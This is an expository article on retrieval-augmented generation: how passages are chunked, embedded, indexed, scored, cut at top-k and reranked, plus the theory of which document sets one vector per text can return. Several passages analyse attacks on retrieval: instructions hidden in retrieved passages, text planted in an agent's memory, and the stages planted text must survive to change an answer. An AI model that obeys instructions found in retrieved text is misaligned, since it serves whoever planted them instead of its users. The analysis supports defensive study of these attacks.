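# How retrieval decides what a language model reads, believes and does

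## How a retrieved passage gets from a document store into a model's context

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer a question using passages found by a search. Without RAG, the model relies on what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date, leaves out private files and comes with no source a reader could check. A RAG system adds a document store, such as a company's manuals, a copy of Wikipedia or the open web, and a program that searches it. The program picks a few passages and puts them, with the question, into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes.

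Before the model starts to answer, the search determines which documents it receives. If the store holds the right document but the search returns a different one, the model can answer correctly only from what it learned in training. If the search returns the right document, the model may still overlook or misread it. The user sees a wrong answer in both cases, but fixing the first failure requires a better search, while fixing the second requires a model that uses the documents it receives more accurately.

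### Origins

Until 2020, systems that paired a search engine with a reading model nearly always searched by matching words. Then Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained two neural networks to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and compared those lists instead of the words, a method called dense retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for word matching. Dense retrieval did better on four of the five question sets tested. On the fifth, SQuAD, word matching did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably in part because the people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

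A month later Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, connected this retriever to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters, and gave the method its name. One of their experiments isolates the store's contribution. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, asked who held each office, and ran the model with the same parameters over a Wikipedia copy from each date. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 copy but 12% with the 2018 copy, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy but 4% with the 2016 copy. This is an easy case because a small model retains little from training, and a larger one might keep giving the answers it learned there.

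Both systems searched once per question, using the question itself as the query, which suits questions that one passage can answer. Karpukhin and colleagues cite work from 2019 that reformulated the question and searched again, and *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (2020) applied dense retrieval to questions whose answers depend on linking several documents. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), as described by Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a stretch of low-confidence text in the draft triggers a new query. The review framework in Igbekele and Daramola's *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) treats "agentic" RAG as the step beyond static systems. An agent is a language model that works in a loop and chooses its own searches and other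 actions, so what it reads early affects what it searches for later. Each individual search still goes through much the same stages.

### From document to index

The typical pipeline, described stage by stage in *RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026), begins before anyone asks a question. A program collects the documents and cuts them into passages, or chunks. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) uses test passages of about 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to match common practice.

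A retrieval system gives the model passages rather than whole documents, so where a document is split affects what the model reads. If a table and the sentence explaining it are in different passages, the model may get the table without the explanation. If a long definition is split, the model may get only the first half. Developers often let neighbouring passages overlap by some words, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

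An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers made so that related texts get similar lists. In the 2020 system, BERT, a language-processing network of the time, turned each passage into 768 numbers, and a second BERT network did the same for questions. The networks processed passages and questions separately. This deliberate trade-off let the system compute all 21 million passage embeddings in advance, because they did not depend on the question. The computation took Karpukhin and colleagues about 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index took another 8.5 hours.

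Comparing one question with every passage would mean 21 million comparisons of 768 numbers each, or some 16 billion multiplications. The system avoided most of that work by using an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, in which each vector is linked to some of its near neighbours. A small share of the vectors also belong to sparser upper layers with longer links. A search starts at the top, moves to whichever neighbour is closer to the query, drops a layer when no neighbour is closer, and collects the best vectors it meets at the bottom. With this index the retriever handled 995 questions per second and returned 100 passages for each. The technique is called approximate nearest-neighbour search because it visits only a small part of the store and may miss a passage that would have scored higher than those it returns.

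### Scoring

For a question vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$, each with $d$ entries, the usual scores are the dot product and the cosine:

$$q\cdot p=\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\,p_i \qquad\qquad \cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions affect the score. For vectors of length 1, the two scores are the same. For others they can differ, because doubling a passage's vector doubles its dot product but doesn't change its cosine. Karpukhin and colleagues chose the dot product after the cosine did worse in tests.

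What a high score means depends on how the networks learned to produce it. For every training question they received one passage with the answer, $p^+$, and several without it, $p^-_j$. Training then lowered the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\,q\cdot p^+}}{e^{\,q\cdot p^+}+\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot p^-_j}}$$

which is small when the right passage outscores the wrong ones. The choice of wrong passages mattered a good deal. When the training added, for each question, one passage that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer, the share of Natural Questions development questions with an answer among the top five passages rose from 55.8% to 65.8%. Lookalikes of this sort are apparently a large part of what a retriever gets wrong when nothing in its training warns against them.

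Lexical retrieval matches words and doesn't use embeddings. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains. Rare words in the store add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also lowers the scores of long passages, since their length makes matches more likely. It is good at finding distinctive names and phrases but poor at handling paraphrase. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" is answered by a sentence about the actor who played "the villain Sauron", but BM25 doesn't match "bad guy" with "villain".

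Hybrid retrieval combines the BM25 and dense retrieval scores. The 2020 version took the 2,000 best passages by each method and ranked the union by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dot product. On SQuAD, this raised top-20 accuracy from 63.2% for dense retrieval alone to 71.5%. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 78.4% to 76.6%.

### The top-k cut

Whatever the score, the retriever passes on only the $k$ best passages, the top-k. A toy case with two numbers per embedding shows what the cut can do. Suppose someone asks in what year the (invented) Aldmoor bridge opened, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). The store holds four passages:

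| Passage | Content | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Repeats the question: visitors often ask in what year the Aldmoor bridge opened | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| A | The crossing at Aldmoor carried its first traffic in 1931 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| B | The length and weight of the Aldmoor bridge | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| C | The history of Aldmoor's market | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

All the vectors have length 1, so dot product and cosine are equal. A's score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With $k=1$ the model receives only D, which repeats the question without answering it. With $k=2$ it receives D and A. A scores only 0.04 less than D, but at $k=1$ every passage below first place is left out of the context, however close its score. The ranking is correct by the retriever's own measure, because D is the most similar text in the store to the question.

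The standard measure of retrieval success is recall@k, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the top $k$. A is the only relevant passage here, so recall@1 is 0 and recall@2 is 1. Karpukhin and colleagues instead report top-k accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the $k$ passages contains the answer. If four passages in a store are relevant and the retriever returns one of them, the question counts as a full success under top-k accuracy, but recall@k is 25%. This difference matters a lot when the question needs all four passages.

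### Reranking, assembly, generation

Many pipelines add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and so can detect that D contains no date. Its score for a passage depends on the question, so scores can't be computed in advance, and scoring 21 million passages for each query is infeasible. The reranker therefore scores only a shortlist supplied by the retriever. In the notation of *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026), a retriever picks $m$ documents from a store of $M$ and a reranker picks $k$ of those $m$. The test pipeline in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents and keeps five.

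A reranker can promote only passages that the retriever has returned. In the bridge example, the reranker could move A to the top of a shortlist of two, and the model would get the date even if its context had room for only one passage. A shortlist of one would leave A out, so the reranker could not promote it.

Retrieved passages may go through other steps before the model reads them. The pipeline in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compresses them to half their length, keeping the spans that look most relevant. It doesn't drop or reorder passages, and the measured gain in faithfulness to the sources is only 0.01. But a step like this can cut the one sentence that mattered, so the model never sees it even though the passage counts as retrieved.

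A program then assembles the prompt. Itai and colleagues write the context as a triple $(\tau, q, C)$, consisting of a task instruction, the user's question and the set of retrieved passages. They instruct the model to answer from the passages and to say when the passages contain no evidence. The model receives all three parts as one run of text, which is why an instruction hidden in a passage can compete with the legitimate one.

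From the context the answering model generates its answer token by token. Lewis and colleagues did this in a way that makes the effect of the cut explicit. In one of their two variants, the generator worked on each retrieved passage $z$ separately, and the system added up the results for question $x$ and answer $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

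Here $p_\eta$ is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the generator produces the answer given that passage. The sum includes only the top $k$ passages. Pipelines like that of Itai and colleagues instead put all the selected passages into one context, which lets the model combine them but also lets one passage interfere with another. The text in the context does not fully determine the answer in either design. On Natural Questions, the model of Lewis and colleagues was right on 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have drawn on its parameters or on indirect clues for those answers.

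### Similar, relevant, useful

The bridge example shows the difference between similarity and relevance. Similarity is the score the retriever computes, and D has the highest. Relevance depends on what a passage contains. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) counts a passage as relevant if it contains the answer or information that directly supports it, distracting if it closely resembles the question but lacks such information, and random if it neither resembles the question nor contains such information. By these definitions, A is relevant and D is a distractor.

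Usefulness brings in the model. Zhang and colleagues define it, for a passage $d$, a model $\mathcal{L}$ and a question $q$, as the accuracy of the answer with the passage minus the accuracy without any:

$$u(d;\mathcal{L},q)=\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q,d))-\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{L}(q,\varnothing))$$

An answer to a single question is right or wrong, so $u$ is 1, 0 or −1. If a model gives the bridge's correct opening date only when A is in its context, A has a usefulness of 1. If the model also gives the correct date without A, A has a usefulness of 0, although it is just as relevant. If a model gives the correct date without D but replies that nobody is sure once D is in its context, D has a usefulness of −1. A useful passage therefore has to supply the right information where the model lacks it, in a form the model can use.

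Zhang and colleagues tested whether usefulness varies from model to model by identifying the useful passages for four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on six question sets. Each model answered best with its own useful passages and worse with those of the other models, while passages that human annotators had marked as evidence often came second. This ordering follows partly from the definition, since a model's useful passages are ones it has already succeeded with. But if usefulness depended only on the passage, all four models would have the same useful passages, and swapping them would make no difference.

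The formula scores each passage separately, a limit its inventors acknowledge, but a passage's value also depends on the other passages in the context. *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measures a passage's influence by removing it from the retrieved list and recording how much the quality of the answer falls. Suppose the context holds two copies of A. Removing either one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though either copy alone would have a usefulness of 1. The paper's selection rule keeps the passages with positive influence. Taken literally, and with quality measured only as right or wrong, the rule would discard both copies and lose the date.

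For decades, retrieval research has aimed mostly at relevance, partly because annotators can label it more easily than usefulness. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) argues that when a model reads the results, retrieval should aim for usefulness to that model. A typical retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the query, using similarity as a proxy for relevance and relevance as a proxy for usefulness.

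### Retrieval, selection and use

For a text in the store to change an answer, the retriever has to return it, the later stages have to keep it, and the model has to act on it. The chance that it changes the output is the product of three chances:

$$P(\text{change})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{selected}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{selected})$$

The chance that a passage is retrieved, multiplied by the chance that it is then selected, gives the chance of exposure, meaning that the passage is in the context the model reads. If the retriever returns a passage for 80% of the questions it is relevant to, the reranker keeps it in half of those cases, and the model acts on it in half of the remaining cases, the passage changes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the answers. Yin and colleagues track the same three events, which they call retrieval survival, reranking exposure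 and generation success. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) multiplies measured rates in the same way for text planted in an agent's stored memory, with one more factor for whether the text gets into the memory.

Each probability is conditional on the event before it, so rates from separate experiments can't simply be multiplied. An edit that makes a passage more persuasive may also make it less similar to the question. In Yin and colleagues' product-search tests, rewriting the tenth-ranked document pushed it out of the retriever's top ten about one time in five. *Hidden in Memory* uses an approximation sign instead of an equals sign when it takes the rate of use from one set-up to complete the calculation for another.

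The product also doesn't capture how a passage that never reaches the model can change an answer by taking another passage's place. Suppose the shortlist has room for one passage and D displaces A. If a filter then discards D, the model reads neither. In the formula, this appears only as a lower chance of retrieval for A.

No single kind of study measures all of this well. Controlled tests of retrievers cover only retrieval, as does the mathematical theory of which sets of passages can ever rank at the top when each text has a single embedding. Experiments that vary the passage length, the value of $k$ or the reranker measure retrieval and selection. If they also grade the answers, they measure the combined effect of all the stages.

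Experiments on the answering model place chosen passages directly in its context, so they test only how well the model uses them. Itai and colleagues wrote 114 questions about invented companies and products so that models could not answer from memory. They mixed the passages that held the evidence with others that merely resembled them or shared the question's keywords. No model got more than 90% right. Older figures from Karpukhin and colleagues suggest a much larger loss at this stage. Their reading model did best on Natural Questions when given 50 passages per question. The answer appeared in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions and in the top 100 for 85.4%, so the share for the top 50 must lie between those figures. Yet the model's answer matched the reference for 41.5% of questions. Part of the gap arises because the marking rejected correct answers that were worded differently,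 and part because some passages contained the right string without supporting the answer.

Attack experiments use two designs that are easy to confuse in a headline. A frozen-context test puts the altered text directly into the model's context, so it measures use alone. An end-to-end test puts the text in the document store, where the retriever and reranker process it like any other document, so it measures retrieval and use together. In experiments with agents, repeated searches give the text more chances to reach the context. If each of five searches had an independent 20% chance of exposing the text, the chance of at least one exposure would be $1-0.8^5$, about 67%.

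Auditors of a deployed assistant usually have only its questions, its answers and perhaps its citations, so they can seldom tell which stage caused a failure. Laboratory counts can have the same problem. Maiztegui and colleagues recorded 21,633 failures in 72,000 test runs over 24 combinations of language model and embedding model, but this 30% failure rate combines failed searches with misread passages. It is also not an estimate of everyday error, because the questions were chosen to provoke failure. An incident report can show that a text was retrieved, selected and acted on at least once, but not how often each of these happens.

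## Theory: which sets of documents one vector per text can return

Training affects how well a dense retriever chooses its top $k$ passages, but geometry limits which sets it can return, regardless of training. A given set of $k$ passages may have no query vector that ranks all of them above the rest. In that case, no question can bring exactly that set into the model's context.

In the Aldmoor bridge example, the four passages lie on a quarter circle in the order B, D, A, C. Suppose someone asks how long the bridge is and when it opened, and the context has room for two passages. B gives the length and A the date, but no query vector in the plane returns them together, because D lies between them. A straight line must separate the two returned passages from the others, and it cuts the circle into two arcs, so the two passages must be neighbours on the circle. Only four of the six possible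 pairs can be returned: B and D, D and A, A and C, and (for a query that points away from all four) C and B. With three numbers per embedding instead of two, the passages could be at the corners of a tetrahedron, and some query would return each pair.

### A lower bound on the dimension

How many dimensions does a store of a million documents need? Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound for retrievers whose vectors all have length 1, as those of nearly all leading models do. Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the document vectors, in $d$ dimensions. The theorem assumes that every set $S$ of $k$ documents has a query vector $u_S$ that scores each member of the set at least $2\gamma$ above every other document:

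$$\min_{i\in S} u_S\cdot v_i \;\ge\; \max_{j\notin S} u_S\cdot v_j + 2\gamma$$

A real system needs some such gap, because rounding and small changes of wording shift the scores. The conclusion is

$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^d,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad d\ge\frac{\log\binom nk}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom nk$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents.

The proof packs balls into a larger ball. Take two different sets $S$ and $T$, a document $i$ that belongs only to $S$ and a document $j$ that belongs only to $T$. The query $u_S$ scores $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and $u_T$ scores $j$ at least $2\gamma$ above $i$. Adding the two inequalities gives

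$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ have length 1, so $v_i-v_j$ has length at most 2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so $u_S-u_T$ must have length at least $2\gamma$. Any two of the queries are therefore at least $2\gamma$ apart, and balls of radius $\gamma$ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$ around the origin. Each of the $\binom nk$ sets has its own small ball, and volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so $\binom nk \le ((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$.

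For a million documents, $k=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, there are about $2.8\times10^{53}$ sets. The logarithm of that number is 123.05 and the logarithm of 11 is 2.398, so $d$ must be at least 51.3, or 52 in whole dimensions. That is far fewer than the 768 dimensions of the retriever Karpukhin and colleagues built in 2020. The figures that alarmed people come from larger $k$. With the same number of documents and the same $\gamma$, $k=100$ gives 425 dimensions and $k=1000$ gives 3,296. Weller and colleagues regard $\gamma=0.1$ as roughly standard in practice. Most web-scale search uses fewer than a thousand dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

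The proof counts only the sets that users ask for. If they only ever ask for $Q$ different sets, $Q$ replaces $\binom nk$, however many documents the store holds. A trillion different sets would raise the bound to only 12 dimensions at the same $\gamma$, so the theorem requires many dimensions only when the number of sets is astronomically large.

### Vectors fitted directly to the answers

A lower bound may lie far below the true requirement. To get closer to that requirement, Weller and colleagues gave each document and query a free vector, not computed from any text, and used an optimiser to adjust the vectors until every pair of documents ranked highest for its own query. They then added documents until the optimiser failed. It succeeded with about 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 99 in 18 dimensions and 626 in 45 dimensions.

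A cubic curve fits these points closely. Extrapolating it gives limits of about 4 million documents at 1,024 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096. The largest dimension Weller and colleagues tested was 45, so the second figure extends the curve about ninety-fold. They took the results as a best case for any embedding model, because a real model has to compute its vectors from text and so has less freedom than the optimiser. The results are a best case only if the optimiser finds a working arrangement of vectors whenever one exists.

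### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built a test in plain English, called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X", each answered by two documents. All the answers come from the same 46 documents, because 46 is the smallest number of documents that form more than 1,000 pairs. The questions use nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A small version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

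The table gives the share of relevant documents each system found, with every model at its full dimension. BEIR is a widely used collection of ordinary retrieval tests.

| System | LIMIT, recall@100 | Small LIMIT, recall@2 | BEIR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% | 56.4 |
| GritLM | 12.9% | 38.4% | 57.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% | 62.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 8.3% | 29.5% | 57.1 |
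| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% | 62.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.3% | 19.4% | 55.2 |
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% | not given |

None of the embedding models tested reached 20% recall@100 on a simple task. The embedding model with the best BEIR score came second to last. BM25, which only matches words, was close to perfect. It can be seen as a vector method with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, and Weller and colleagues attribute its success to that high number of dimensions.

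The task was also easier for BM25 because each question repeats a word from its answer. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked in the small version with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25 lost more than 89% of its score, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3, and fell below most of the embedding models.

The theorem does not explain why the embedding models fail on LIMIT. LIMIT requires 1,000 different sets, and for that many sets at $\gamma=0.1$ the bound is 3 dimensions. In the experiment with free vectors, 12 dimensions were enough for every pair among 46 documents. The models in the table have at least 1,024 dimensions, and most have 3,072 or 4,096. Weller and colleagues note the mismatch and suspect "other architectural weaknesses", though their abstract presents LIMIT as a case where the theoretical limit appears in practice.

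Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained an ordinary embedding model on questions like LIMIT's but about other things people like, and recall@10 never rose above 2.8%. When they trained it on the test questions, it reached 85.5% recall@2 with vectors of only 32 numbers. The second result shows that 32 dimensions are enough to represent nearly all the answers, and that a real text encoder can produce such vectors. It comes from overfitting, though, so it doesn't measure performance on new questions.

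The content of the documents is a likelier cause of the failure than the dimension of the vectors. A vector for a LIMIT document has to preserve dozens of unrelated likes, any one of which may be the subject of the question, and ordinary training seldom rewards that. Scores do rise with dimension. On the small version of LIMIT, Promptriever's recall@2 went from 6.1% with its vectors cut to 32 numbers to 54.3% with all 4,096. But cutting a trained vector discards whatever the model had stored in the missing part, so the rise mostly measures how widely a model spreads its information.

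### How few dimensions suffice without a gap

The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper did not require a score gap. It related the dimension to sign rank, the smallest rank of a matrix with a given pattern of plus and minus signs. Weller and colleagues acknowledge in the later version that Alon, Frankl and Rödl had shown in 1985 that for sets of $k$ documents, sign rank depends only on $k$, not on the total number of documents.

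Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, made that point the centre of a reply, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. They proved that $2k$ dimensions are enough to return every set of up to $k$ documents from a store of any size, and that fewer than $k-1$ are never enough for large stores. For pairs, $2k$ is 4, and a small case shows why 4 works. Give document number $t$ the vector $(t,t^2,t^3,t^4)$. To fetch documents 2 and 3, use the query $(60,-37,10,-1)$. The score of document $t$ is then

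$$60t-37t^2+10t^3-t^4 = 36-(t-2)^2(t-3)^2$$

The squared term is zero for documents 2 and 3 and positive for all others. Documents 2 and 3 score 36, documents 1 and 4 score 32, document 5 scores 0, and the rest score less. The same method gives a query for any other pair, however many documents the store holds.

Points on this curve are the corners of a shape called a cyclic polytope, in which an edge joins every pair of corners. No three-dimensional polytope with five or more corners has this property, as *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) notes in its primer on these shapes.

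So arrangements exist in 4 dimensions for more than about 10 documents, but the optimiser of Weller and colleagues could not find them. Their curve describes what one training procedure finds. Wang and colleagues also showed this by training only the document vectors and fixing each query at the average of the two documents it should return. Fixing the queries can only remove solutions, because any arrangement that works this way would also have counted as a success with free queries. Yet the number of documents that fitted grew roughly exponentially with the dimension, compared with only cubic growth when the optimiser trained the queries too.

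Part of the difference comes from the training loss. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, repeated the free-vector experiment for pairs with two losses. InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues used, compares the documents' scores with one another for each query, while the sigmoid loss treats each query and document as a separate yes-or-no decision. InfoNCE gave much the same curve as before. With the sigmoid loss, the required dimension stayed close to 5, almost regardless of the number of documents. (With vectors of length 1, the construction needs $2k + 1$ dimensions, which is 5 for pairs.) Weller and colleagues had defended InfoNCE as the loss designed to produce the widest gap, but in this experiment the sigmoid loss also produced wider gaps.

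Wang and colleagues found that simple embedding baselines could overfit the LIMIT dataset and beat the scores reported for the large models. One vector per text is evidently enough to represent the dataset, but this doesn't help anyone build a retriever that works on new questions.

The 4-dimensional construction is also unusable as it stands. Document 1,000,000 would have a fourth coordinate of $10^{24}$. After the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the guaranteed difference in score between a right and a wrong document is tiny. For a million documents and $k=2$, Bangachev and colleagues derive a guarantee of about $4\times10^{-26}$ for this type of construction, while ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits. *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval?* proves that with $B$ bits per coordinate, $Bd$ must grow at least in proportion to $k\ln n$, so if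 the dimension stays fixed as the store grows, the precision must increase without limit.

Counting the possible queries shows why, at least when the query has the same precision as the documents. A query of $d$ coordinates with $B$ bits each can take $2^{Bd}$ values, and each value returns one set. To make every set of $k=10$ documents from a million returnable, the query therefore needs at least 178 bits. Six 32-bit coordinates are enough to provide them, so at this size and precision the count rules out only vectors with fewer than six coordinates.

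### The largest gap that any dimension allows

If a gap of zero is too fragile and a positive gap makes the required dimension grow with the store, the dimension needed depends on the size of the gap, which has an upper limit. Suppose all document vectors are at right angles to one another, the most favourable arrangement one could picture. A query of length 1 that favours $k$ of them equally must divide its length among $k$ directions. It scores $1/\sqrt k$ with each of the $k$ and 0 with the rest, so the gap is $1/\sqrt k$.

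Hardly anything better exists. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap for sets of $k$ among $n$ documents can never exceed

$$\varepsilon_\star=\frac{n}{\sqrt{k\,(n-1)(n-k)}}$$

which is very nearly $1/\sqrt k$ when $n$ is much larger than $k$. The reason lies in averages. A gap of $\varepsilon$ for a set forces the average vector of that set to lie at least $\varepsilon$ away from the average of the remaining documents. But the average of $k$ randomly chosen unit vectors strays from the overall average by only about $1/\sqrt k$, just as an average of many measurements varies less than a single one. If every set must have the gap, typical sets must have it as well.

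Weller and colleagues' examples use $\gamma=0.1$, which means a gap of 0.2. In a large store, the ceiling on the gap falls as $k$ grows, from 0.2 at $k=25$ to about 0.1 at $k=100$ and about 0.03 at $k=1000$. No embedding of any dimension therefore meets the condition behind the $k=100$ and $k=1000$ columns of their table.

The theorem is still true, because it covers only what would follow if the condition held. But 3,296 can't be read as the number of dimensions a system needs and lacks, because a gap of 0.2 for every set of 1,000 documents is impossible with any number of dimensions. The next table uses the ceiling in Weller and colleagues' formula, for a million documents.

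| $k$ | Minimum $d$ at a gap of 0.2 | Largest possible gap | Minimum $d$ at the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.71 | 21 |
| 10 | 52 | 0.32 | 62 |
| 100 | 425 (gap impossible) | 0.10 | 335 |
| 1000 | 3,296 (gap impossible) | 0.03 | 1,899 |

A smaller gap lowers the minimum, so the last column shows the largest minimum the formula gives for any gap that exists. For $k=1000$, that minimum is still more dimensions than most web-scale systems use, so that part of the warning is still correct. But a pipeline that gives a model five or ten passages falls in the upper rows, where the minimum is less than a tenth of the 768 dimensions in use since 2020.

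### How fast the dimension must grow

These minimums are only lower bounds, so they cannot show that a modest dimension is enough. Bangachev and colleagues provide upper bounds. They define the margin $m$ of an embedding by requiring every relevant document to score at least $m$ and every irrelevant one at most $-m$, a gap of $2m$. A wide margin lets a system tolerate small changes in a document and store its vectors at lower precision. With no restriction on dimension, the best margin for all sets of $k$ documents is about $1/(2\sqrt k)$. The corresponding gap of about $1/\sqrt k$ agrees with the ceiling of Wang and colleagues.

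Their main theorem is that an embedding can come as close as one likes to this best margin with a dimension proportional to $k\log n$. The dimension grows very slowly with $n$. Making the store a million times larger, from a million documents to a trillion, only doubles $\log n$.

The proof starts from an ideal embedding in as many dimensions as it needs and projects it down to fewer. In an older argument, the projection had to preserve the dot product of every query with every document, which for this margin led to a dimension of order $k^2\log n$. Bangachev and colleagues project only the documents. For each query, they give a document vector a plus sign if the query should return it and a minus sign if not. A query with margin $m$ exists exactly when no weighted average of these signed vectors is shorter than $m$, so the projection only has to avoid shortening such averages. By a classical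 lemma, averages of order $1/m^2$ vectors come close enough to all the others. With $m$ near $1/(2\sqrt k)$, each of these averages uses order $k$ vectors. The dimension needed grows with the logarithm of the number of such averages, so it is of order $k\log n$.

They also prove that a margin of this size requires a dimension of order at least $k\log(n/k)$, which settles the growth rate when every set of $k$ must be retrievable. The upper bound also applies to stores where people ask for only some of the sets.

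The theorem does not give a usable estimate of how many dimensions are needed. For a million documents, $k=10$ and half the best margin, the constants in the proof give tens of millions of dimensions, although a million would be enough to give each document its own. The constants are surely far larger than necessary, as they tend to be in such proofs, but nobody can tell from this result whether 768 dimensions are plenty or barely enough.

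### Dimension in trained retrievers

That requires training retrievers of different widths. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, using thirteen text encoders from two families, BERT and the newer Ettin, with 4 million to about a billion parameters. They varied the embedding from 32 numbers to 28,672, often well beyond the encoder's own internal width. They measured contrastive entropy, a smooth metric related to the training loss, which falls as the retriever scores relevant passages further above irrelevant ones.

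On questions like those in the training data, the entropy fell along a power law as the dimension grew. Each doubling of the dimension lowered it by less than the one before, and the curve levelled off at a floor that depended on the encoder. On MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with marked passages, the floor was 0.128 for the smallest BERT model and 0.018 for the largest. If the fit holds, widening the small model's vectors will never bring its entropy down to the level the large one can reach. The power law fitted most of the models very well, but for the largest Ettin model on MS MARCO it accounted for only about half of the variation.

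Most MS MARCO test questions have one or two relevant passages. Returning any pair of passages takes only 4 or 5 dimensions in principle, yet these retrievers kept improving as the number of dimensions grew into the thousands. The extra dimensions probably help mainly by making good arrangements of vectors easier to find and widening the gaps between scores, rather than by adding geometric capacity.

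The pattern was less regular outside the training data. Killingback and colleagues also tested matching legal questions to statutes and descriptions of research papers to abstracts, and larger embeddings made the results worse for certain tasks. Larger embeddings also need more storage. The 21 million Wikipedia passages of Karpukhin and colleagues take up about 65 gigabytes at 768 dimensions and 32 bits per number, and would need about 344 gigabytes at 4,096 dimensions.

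### Documents that no query ranks first

So far the unit has been the set. A single document can also be hard to reach, and information retrieval has a measure for that. In 2008 Azzopardi and Vinay defined the retrievability of a document $p$ as

$$r(p)=\sum_{q} o_q\, f(\mathrm{rank}_q(p),c)$$

The sum runs over all queries $q$ that people might pose, and $o_q$ is the likelihood of each. In the simplest version, $f$ is 1 if the document ranks among the first $c$ results and 0 otherwise. With $c=k$, retrievability is the chance that the retriever returns the document for a query drawn at random. A document with zero retrievability never reaches the model.

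Under the dot product, geometry alone can keep a document out of first place. The convex hull of a group of vectors is the region they enclose, and each point in it is a weighted average of those vectors, with positive or zero weights that add up to 1. If $p=\sum_i a_i p_i$ is such an average, then for every query

$$q\cdot p=\sum_i a_i\,(q\cdot p_i)\le\max_i\, q\cdot p_i$$

An average cannot exceed its largest term. For a document strictly inside the hull, the average equals the largest term only if all the surrounding documents have the same score, which happens only when the query is the zero vector.

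Suppose the bridge passages B and C are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two other passages, F and E, are at (−1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4). E lies inside the triangle formed by B, C and F, since it equals 0.5 B + 0.4 C + 0.1 F. Even a unit query in E's direction scores E at 0.57 and both B and C at 0.71. But E can come second, because the query (1, 0) ranks the passages B, E, C, F. So a passage inside the convex hull of the others can't be returned at $k=1$, but it may still be returned at larger $k$.

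Vectors of length 1 avoid the problem. They all lie on the surface of a sphere, and no point on that surface is an average of other points on it. A query equal to a document's vector scores 1 with that document and less with any document whose vector differs, so every document without an exact duplicate ranks first for at least one query. Cosine similarity has the same effect because it ignores length. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever used the plain dot product, so the problem could occur there. The number of passages that a trained retriever can never rank first for this reason has to be measured. It may be small, because in hundreds of dimensions a point can easily lie outside the hull of many others.

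### Possible queries and actual questions

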